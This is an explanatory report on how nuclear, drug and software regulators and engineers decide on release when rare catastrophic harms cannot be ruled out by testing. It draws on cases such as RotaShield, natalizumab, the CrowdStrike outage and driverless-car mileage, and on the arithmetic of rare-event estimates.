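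One reason for this flexibility is that core damage has no clear meaning in some designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already liquid. But people who commented on the proposal objected that an applicant could hardly develop a measure of acceptable risk and get it approved within a single application, when the NRC had needed years to develop its own. The NRC replied that applicants could use the existing goals and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". The Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power, predicts in *Part 53* that most developers will fall back on the established benchmarks. If they do, the 1986 goals will be the standard in practice, even though nobody has formally adopted them as one.

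Part 53 also drops the single failure criterion, the nuclear counterpart of the FAA's rule on single failures. According to the NRC's *Part 53*, a broader analysis of risk, defense in depth and performance makes the criterion unnecessary. Developers may also propose sites in towns of more than about 25,000 people if they compare the risks with the benefits to society. Instead of a traditional containment building, they may use one or more barriers that together hold in radioactive material. They may also replace a full PRA, wholly or partly, with another systematic method. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants get more freedom but must prove more.

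These changes make sense for a small reactor that cannot release much radiation. For other new designs, they put more weight on estimates that experience can't yet check. Designers of new reactors typically calculate core damage frequencies at least ten times lower than those of existing plants. At a frequency of 10^-6 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a 0.4% chance of any core damage in 40 years, so 40 years without core damage would be little evidence that the true frequency was 10^-6 rather than 10^-5. A regulator that gives up the single failure criterion therefore needs to examine the applicant's assumptions much more closely.

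In July the NRC (2026) proposed extending risk-based alternatives to the older licensing rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine reported that he denied the agency was rushing but conceded that some of the final rules would miss the president's deadline.

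## How are medicines approved when a rare fatal harm cannot be ruled out?

Drug regulators can see how a medicine affects hundreds or thousands of people before they approve it, whereas nuclear regulators cannot run experiments to measure how often reactors melt down. Trials still miss rare harms. A medicine that kills one patient in 10,000 will probably kill nobody in an ordinary set of trials, but it would kill about 100 people if a million took it. The catastrophe in this field is usually a patient's death, and regulators set no general limit on its probability.

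### A judgment without a limit

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Because every drug can do harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), its guidance for companies, describes how reviewers make that judgment. They consider four subjects:

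1. **The condition:** how serious the disease is and how it affects patients' lives.
2. **Current treatments:** how well they work, how safe they are and which patients they fail.
3. **Benefit:** how large the drug's effect is, how long it lasts and whether it matters to patients.
4. **Risk and risk management:** how severe, likely and reversible the harms are, and whether doctors can predict, detect or prevent them.

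For each topic, reviewers record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions. They then weigh everything together without calculating a score. The FDA calls this a "qualitative, subjective judgment". Companies may submit calculations that combine benefits and harms, but these do not determine the decision.

The FDA accepts more risk, and more uncertainty about the size of that risk, when patients are seriously ill and have no good alternative than when users are healthy. A single limit for all medicines would work badly. If the FDA refused every drug with a risk of death above 1 in 1,000, it would ban many cancer drugs that save far more patients than they kill, but allow a hay fever tablet that killed 900 of every million users. The drawback of this flexibility is that companies and patients cannot know in advance how much risk the agency will accept.

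The FDA has to judge a drug for everyone likely to take it, so it may refuse one that some well-informed patients would choose to take. If reviewers can identify the patients who would benefit most, the agency can approve the drug only for them.

### What a trial without deaths can show

Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of killing each patient, and *n* patients take it in trials. The chance that none of them dies from it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with no deaths, statisticians commonly look for the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

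(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound on the risk is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new procedure. The approximation works well for more than about 30 patients.

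| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 22% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost zero | 5% |

Even if a drug kills none of the 3,000 patients in its trials, its risk of death could be 1 in 1,000, because a drug that dangerous would cause no deaths in 1 out of 20 sets of trials that size. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 patients.

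American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on a guideline, ICH E1A, for drugs meant for long-term use against diseases that do not threaten life. The US agency published it as the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). Under the guideline, companies should treat about 1,500 people in all, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. Regulators do not expect trials of this size to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. For a harm that appears only late in the first year of treatment, the evidence may come from only 100 people. If none of them has it, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3%.

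Regulators cannot require 30,000 patients for every drug, because many rare diseases have fewer patients than that. Larger trials also take longer. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, 2,000 people it could have saved would die during two more years of trials, perhaps while researchers looked for a harm that does not exist. In 2005 guidance, the FDA suggested that larger trials may be appropriate for preventive vaccines, which healthy people take, and for drugs that would compete with a safe and effective treatment.

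The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the risk. Suppose an old drug kills 1 patient in 1,000, and a new one has killed none of 1,500. A regulator who treated the new drug's upper bound of 1 in 500 as its risk would prefer the old drug, although the evidence favors the new one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire. They recommend considering the whole range of plausible values and using everything known about the risk, which for a drug might include animal tests and experience with similar drugs.

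The rule of three also assumes that doctors would recognize a harm caused by the drug, which is difficult when the same harm happens to people who never took it.

### RotaShield

On 31 August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In the vaccine's trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 who received a placebo developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one section of the intestine slides into the next. The condition can be fatal if untreated, and it also occurs in unvaccinated infants.

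Intussusception was more than twice as common in the vaccinated group, but there were only six cases. If the vaccine had no effect, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six would occur in the vaccinated group, which was larger. The researchers had not designed the trials to test for this harm, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The vaccine's label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and health officials watched for it.

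By 7 July 1999 they had 15 reports, and they suspended vaccination. The manufacturer, Wyeth-Lederle, withdrew the vaccine on 15 October, by which time 101 cases had been confirmed, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* reports a later estimate that RotaShield caused about one case per 10,000 infants (range 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000). At that rate the vaccine would have added only one case in the original trials, so no analysis of those trials could have settled whether it caused the condition.

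The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Cases of intussusception were evenly distributed between the vaccine and placebo groups, and *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* says these trials should have revealed a risk like RotaShield's. But only about half the infants received a vaccine, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have caused about three extra cases in each trial. The trials were therefore much better at excluding the higher estimates of RotaShield's risk than the lower ones.

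After millions of infants had received the new rotavirus vaccines, researchers found about one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in several countries, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. Health authorities kept using the vaccines because they prevented far more harm than they caused. Even pooled trials can miss a risk this small. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined trials that followed infants for a year and found 37 cases in each group, but the result was still compatible with 1.4 extra cases per 10,000 infants.

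### Whether the withdrawal cost lives

Before vaccines, rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in low-income countries. Critics of the withdrawal argue that a risk too high for American infants was well worth taking in countries where rotavirus killed so many people.

Suppose that 1 child in 300 would die of rotavirus, roughly the world average at the time, and that the vaccine would prevent half of these deaths. Vaccinating a million infants would save about 1,670 lives and cause about 100 bowel obstructions. Even if every obstruction were fatal, the vaccine would save more than 16 times as many children as it killed. In the United States, rotavirus killed only a few dozen of the roughly four million children born each year, so vaccinating a million infants could save at most about ten lives. It would also prevent thousands of hospital stays, but the benefits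 and harms were much closer in size.

Poorer countries also had reasons for caution. Nobody had shown how well RotaShield worked in the poorest ones, where hospitals were also less able to treat an obstruction. Governments would have had to explain why they were giving their children a vaccine that Americans had rejected. But children died while countries waited for another vaccine. The first approvals of the next vaccines came in 2004 in Mexico and 2006 in the United States. If RotaShield had reached only one in ten of the children at risk and prevented half of their deaths, it would have saved between 18,000 and 30,000 lives in each year of the delay.

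The American withdrawal was therefore defensible for American infants, especially since early estimates of the risk were higher than later ones. The greater mistake was letting a decision based on American benefits determine what happened in other countries. The break-even probability described earlier depends on the benefit, which was hundreds of times larger in some countries than in others.

### Natalizumab

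Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on the first year of results from two-year trials, which showed that it reduced relapses by about two-thirds. In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, learned that two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills and leaves many survivors severely disabled. The companies suspended sales on 28 February.

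Two cases were enough because PML almost never occurs in people with multiple sclerosis unless a drug has weakened their immune system. Under the FDA's 2005 guidance, a few well-documented cases of a normally very rare harm are a warning even without a control group, but a common harm needs a comparison. RotaShield's five bowel obstructions could have been due to chance, but chance was a very unlikely explanation for the PML cases.

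Investigators re-examined the patients who had taken natalizumab in trials and found a third case, originally diagnosed as a brain tumor. Two of the three patients had died. Three cases among about 3,100 patients implied a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months, with a plausible range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 360.

Patients with multiple sclerosis asked the FDA to bring natalizumab back, and in June 2006 the agency allowed it to return with restricted distribution. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and only registered pharmacies and infusion centers could supply it. Patients had to enroll and confirm that they understood the danger. Nurses checked for new symptoms before each infusion, and doctors re-examined patients at three months, at six months and every six months after that. The FDA generally recommended the drug for patients whom other treatments had failed. It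 told doctors to use the drug on its own, because both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had also been taking interferon.

Natalizumab thus returned to the market even though its harm was about ten times as likely as RotaShield's and much worse. The different outcomes make sense under the FDA's framework because RotaShield was given to healthy infants, few of whom would have become dangerously ill from rotavirus in the United States. Natalizumab was given to adults who were already losing the ability to walk or see, had often tried the alternatives, and could decide for themselves.

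The estimated PML risk of 1 in 1,000 turned out to be too low. By early 2012 there were 212 cases among about 99,600 patients treated with natalizumab, or 1 in 470, and about a fifth of those 212 patients had died. But doctors had also learned which patients were most at risk. The risk was about 1 in 11,000 for patients with no antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 1 in 90 for patients who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could then steer the high-risk group toward other drugs and worry much less about giving natalizumab to the low-risk group. Three cases were too few to reveal these differences, so doctors learned about them only after more patients had taken the drug without an antibody test and developed PML.

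### Learning after approval

Regulators rely on learning more about a drug after they approve it. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to databases. The FDA can also require the company to run further studies or add a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent safety warning. It can narrow the group of patients the drug is approved for, restrict distribution or, rarely, take the drug off the market.

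Reports of side effects are better for detecting a problem than for measuring it. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000 and 100,000 people take it in its first year, about ten will die. If doctors report one death in ten, the regulator will receive a single report, which may look like a coincidence. Reporting works best for unusual harms that soon follow a dose, and worst for harms that appear years later and are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks. It also depends on harms occurring one patient at a time, so that regulators can act before most users are exposed.

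Regulators can narrow an approval, as the FDA did with the gene therapy Elevidys. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. In June 2025 the FDA warned that two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and the manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped supplying the therapy for such patients. That November the FDA added a boxed warning and limited the approval to patients aged four or older who can still walk. It also advised weekly liver tests for at least three months and told patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months.

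The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. Even if none of them suffers liver failure, the study could not exclude a risk of 1 in 100, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%. Monitoring can catch liver damage early, but doctors cannot respond by stopping the therapy, since patients receive it only once.

### One vaccine, two verdicts

Regulators can disagree even when they see much the same harm. In November 2023 the FDA approved Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The FDA used accelerated approval, which let the manufacturer, Valneva, sell the vaccine before confirming its clinical benefit. Ixchiq contains a weakened live virus, and some recipients developed an illness like chikungunya. In May 2025 US health agencies recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over.

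The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed 28 serious cases, including three deaths, after vaccination with the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq. About 36,000 people worldwide had received a dose when the review began. According to EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025), most of the serious cases were in people who were at least 65 or had other illnesses, but older people are also most at risk from chikungunya. In July 2025, the agency lifted its temporary ban on vaccinating people over 65 and advised doctors to use the vaccine only where there was a significant risk of infection.

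The FDA lifted its pause on 6 August and strengthened the warnings, then suspended the vaccine's license 16 days later. The FDA (2025) cited 21 hospitalizations and three deaths, one of which it attributed directly to the vaccine, and said the benefits did not outweigh the risks "under most plausible scenarios". Three weeks later, the European Commission made the EMA's more permissive advice binding. Valneva withdrew its US application in January 2026, after the FDA blocked further trials while it investigated a new case in a younger adult (Valneva, 2026). The company still lists the vaccine as approved in Europe and Canada from the age of 12, and in Britain and Brazil for ages 18 to 59.

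Whether the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how likely a person is to catch the virus. If chikungunya kills about 1 in 1,000 people who catch it, and the vaccine caused one death in 36,000 doses, even a perfectly effective vaccine would prevent more deaths than it caused only among people whose chance of infection was above about 3%. With three deaths in 36,000 doses, that threshold would be about 8%. Few tourists on a two-week trip face that much risk, but an outbreak on the French island of Réunion in 2005 and 2006 infected about a third of the population. These death rates are rough and vary greatly with age, but they support restricting the vaccine to people with a high chance of infection. The EMA did that, whereas the FDA's suspension also denied the vaccine to Americans traveling to an outbreak.

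## How do software organizations decide to release when testing cannot rule out disaster?

A company that runs ordinary software, such as email or online maps, can usually undo a bad release within minutes by restoring the old version, whereas a health agency that withdraws a vaccine cannot take back the doses people have already received. The worst outcome the software company plans for is normally a long outage, so it can release early and learn from small failures. Software that controls an aircraft or a car can kill people before anyone can react, and nobody can test it for long enough to rule this out.

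### Error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running online services, argues that a service should be only as reliable as its users need. An improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the last one, and people whose phone connections fail more often than the service won't notice the difference. For a service that earns $1 million, raising the share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900.

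Product managers choose a target success rate for each service, and the failures that the target permits are the service's error budget. With a target of 99.99%, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget is left. Once the budget runs out, they must stop releasing until the service has recovered or a new month begins, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. Urgent security and bug fixes are exempt.

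Developers want to ship new features, while other engineers have to keep the service running, and the budget gives both groups a number they can accept. Stopping releases is also a sensible remedy, because new code and changed settings trigger most of Google's incidents. AI coding tools may lead to more pauses in releases. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that some organizations want these tools to raise productivity up to fourfold, and that human reviewers can't keep pace. If developers release four times as often and each release is as likely to fail as before, they will use up the budget four times as fast.

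Error budgets work only for failures that are roughly interchangeable. Google's engineers contrast a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, they would consider shutting down the whole service, however much of the budget remained. A budget also gives no warning of a rare disaster. If each release had a 0.5% chance of destroying every customer's data, the service would probably stay within its budget until that happened.

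### Releasing to one percent first

Before a full release, many companies give the new version to a small share of machines and compare them with the rest. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Suppose a company has a million machines and updates 10,000 of them first:

| Share of machines the fault breaks | Broken in the first 1%, on average | Chance that the first 1% shows nothing | Broken in a full release |
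|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | None | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Almost none | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |

The trial catches the worst faults and cuts their damage by 99%, but rarer faults can get through. Even if none of the 10,000 machines fails, about 300 of the full million still could, according to the rule of three from drug trials. A single failure may also look like an everyday crash.

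Engineers have to monitor the trial group separately. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which might pass for normal variation. If the first group does well, engineers extend the release in stages, preferably in different parts of the world. If something unexpected happens, Google's rule is to roll back first and investigate afterward.

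A small trial can miss some faults no matter how many machines it includes. A version that fails only under heavy load may run perfectly at night. A slow fault, such as one that gradually corrupts stored data, may not show up until the trial is over. If the new and old versions share a database, the new one can cause failures on the machines running either version, so comparing the two groups shows no difference. Some outages don't involve a broken part at all. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) opens its chapter on these outages with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them.

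### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed operations, so even ordinary software can do harm that nobody can fully reverse.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs in the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company tested new versions of the program extensively, including through Microsoft's certification. It also sent out small content files that defined the suspicious behavior the program should detect. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and did not release them in stages.

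CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch present since February. A new type of content had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. A rule that checked the 21st would make the program read past the end of the list and crash Windows. In the company's tests, and in the first several updates that customers received, the rules accepted anything in that field, so the program never tried to read it. One of the two new rules in July required a particular value there. The tool that checked content files passed that rule because the tool was also designed for 21 values.

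CrowdStrike had 12 automated test cases, a stress test and several successful updates, but none of them covered the 21st field. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would also have missed the problem.

A staged release would have caught the fault quickly, since computers crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of notification. If 1% of the affected computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging leaves customers who wait for new rules exposed to fast-moving attackers, which is a good reason to hurry when an attack is under way. But the July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), so waiting a few hours would probably have done little harm.

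Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but could not restart the others. Because Falcon loads early in startup, many computers crashed again each time they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike now sends each content update to a small group first, waits for data and then widens the release. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates. The company also began testing every field with specific values and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. The length check protects even the first computer to receive a bad file, which a gradual release can't do.

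### Three billion hours

Two papers from 1993 explain why developers of life-critical software can't rely on testing instead of learning from failures: no feasible amount of testing can show that the software meets a failure limit such as aviation's one in a billion per hour.

The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to patients. If software fails at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes about 3/10^-9, or three billion, hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running continuously. A single failure would make the test longer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. Even with 10,000 copies under test, they would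 expect the first failure after 114 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how confident an observer with no prior opinion of a piece of software should be after it has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next ten is still about 1%. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the software must already have run for a billion without failing. Somebody with strong reasons to trust the software could be more confident, but nearly all of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

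### Ways around the arithmetic

A program should improve during testing as engineers fix the bugs they find, and they could try to extrapolate that trend. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet their requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

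Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the same three versions could fail together as often as about once in 100 hours.

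Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Bishop notes in *Is ultra reliable software needed for safety* that a program proved correct could in principle meet any failure target, but the proof tools or the requirements could still contain mistakes. Boeing's MCAS worked as specified, so proving that it matched its specification would not have prevented either crash.

Aviation mostly relies on development assurance, which accepts a strict engineering process in place of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this approach sets a severe requirement but accepts evidence that can't show whether the software meets it. A development method's past success is also weak evidence. If all ten products made with a method met the requirement, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives the next product a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

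Defenders of the process have used the same arithmetic to justify it, since no regulator can demand a test that takes 300,000 years. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reply that experts still need to say how confident they are that the process worked. If that confidence is too low, the organization can keep the software out of service or openly accept a less strict requirement for its first years. This seems right. A regulator that accepts an unproven system should say that it is taking a risk, instead of implying that somebody has measured the figure of one in a billion.

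### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much easier target than airliners, because human drivers kill people fairly often. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving a company would need, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. If they caused one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot prove the cars are safe before companies sell them.

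Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, therefore needs other evidence. By 2020 it had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Cars as dangerous as the average human driver would have had an 80% chance of causing no deaths in the 20 million real miles. The simulated total was 36 times the mileage RAND's calculation requires, but simulated miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulated pedestrians, sensors and weather behave like real ones.

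Waymo's researchers have also used road data to reconstruct what a car would have done if a human had not taken over. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used to produce them. They describe a safety monitor that can reject the main system's plan and bring the car to a safe state. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the record doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Four monitor errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that doesn't distinguish between these errors can make the software look safer than it is, even to an analyst trying to be cautious.

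A separate monitor makes the testing problem smaller. Suppose a car's main driving system proposes a deadly maneuver once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these. If the two fail independently, the car makes a deadly maneuver once in a billion hours, and a company could realistically test whether each part meets its own target. But if the two share a weakness, such as cameras that fog can blind, they could fail together, and the true rate would be much higher. The same is true of an aircraft's backup systems.

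As driverless fleets grow, their crash records become more useful, but death rates take the longest to establish. Cars exactly as deadly as the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would still have an 11% chance of killing nobody over 200 million miles. Injury rates can be estimated sooner. If injuries were 50 times as common as deaths, 5.5 million miles without an injury would reveal as much about the injury rate as 275 million miles without a death would about the death rate. But a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. The national average also includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads, so matching it would be a modest achievement for a driverless car on city streets. After each software update, the earlier miles count in full only if the update has not made anything worse.

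*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting with limited operation and using the safe record to justify each expansion. Staging limits how many people the company exposes before it learns something, but doesn't by itself lower the total risk. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 20 million miles without a death has an even chance of driving 20 million more without one. If the company splits the next 20 million miles into 20 equal stages, the risk of a death is less than 5% in the first stage but still 50% over all 20. To lower that risk, the company has to study near misses and minor crashes after each stage, and stop if they look bad.

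Other road users never agreed to take part in this experiment, so they deserve strong evidence of safety before it starts. Still, the stakes of a limited trial are modest. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would cause one or two if they were half as dangerous, and about six if they were twice as dangerous. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so learning whether the cars are safer than human drivers could save thousands of lives. A cautious trial on public roads is therefore defensible if the company can stop the whole fleet quickly.

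### When there is no way back

Canary releases, rollback and error budgets work only if the first failures are survivable and somebody notices them in time. Driverless cars only partly meet these conditions, because a failure may kill someone before the company can recall the cars.

Releasing software in stages cannot contain a fault that spreads beyond the machines that received it. Suppose a program copies itself from computer to computer and doubles its reach every ten minutes. Starting from 1% of the machines, it would reach all of them in about 66 minutes. Starting from 0.01% would delay that by only another 66 minutes, so making the trial smaller is a poor substitute for keeping the program off the network. A staged release would also miss a fault that triggers on every machine on a certain date, if the last stage finished before that date.

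Rollback also can't retrieve information that has already spread. A company can shut down a service that leaks medical records, but it can't take the records back from people who have seen them, or recall a program that people have downloaded and copied. Safeguards against these harms have to work the first time. Engineers can isolate the system from the network, limit what it can do, or have it ignore implausible instructions and keep its previous settings. But they have to decide whether those safeguards are good enough before the first release, when they have no failures to learn from.

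## Can a probability below one percent be estimated reliably?

An organization with no failures to learn from still needs some idea of how likely a disaster is. Small probabilities are not unreliable in themselves. A lottery ticket may have a one in 14 million chance of winning, and nobody disputes the figure, because everyone knows how the draw works. The figures in release decisions have weaker support, and how much weaker depends on where they come from:

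| Basis of the estimate | Example | What people can check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted events | Deaths per mile driven | Whether more data give the same rate | Whether the future will resemble the past |
| A model of parts | Core damage frequency | Failure rates of the parts, and predictions about smaller accidents | Whether the model leaves out a cause |
| Expert judgment | Chance of an AI catastrophe | The experts' record on other questions, and whether their answers are consistent | Whether their skill extends to events without precedent |

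With counted events, the amount of data sets the limit, as the rule of three showed for drug trials.

Engineers can estimate probabilities too small to measure directly by multiplying the failure rates of a product's parts. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100, the estimate is one in a million, even if engineers have tested each safeguard only a few hundred times. But those tests don't show that the safeguards fail independently, or that a disaster can't happen some other way. The Fukushima tsunami exposed both weaknesses in estimates of reactor risk.

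Any list of the ways a product could cause a catastrophe is especially doubtful for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Jackson and colleagues also found no consensus on the best way to model such risks, so the best-known estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on expert judgment.

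### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability if the report's reasoning is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

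The report supplies P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. With the same two 1% assumptions, other claims change as follows:

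| Claimed probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Lowering an estimate that is already below about 1 in 10,000 barely reduces the overall probability of catastrophe, because the analysis behind the estimate may be flawed. Possible flaws affect larger estimates less, but they can still matter. If an analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean an even chance of catastrophe, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 170.

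A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right, but the model of the particular case may be too narrow. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a bomb test to yield four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Finally, somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial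 units and another expected metric ones.

### The collider example

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb them and explode more often than astronomers observe. The physicists calculated from the observed rate of explosions that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

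The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk. The safety case did have a gap. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts can therefore miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but the argument's conclusion can still be true.

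Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start near Geneva. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster could be at most 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments like the collider's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, but people could only have observed that outcome, because a disaster would have killed everyone.

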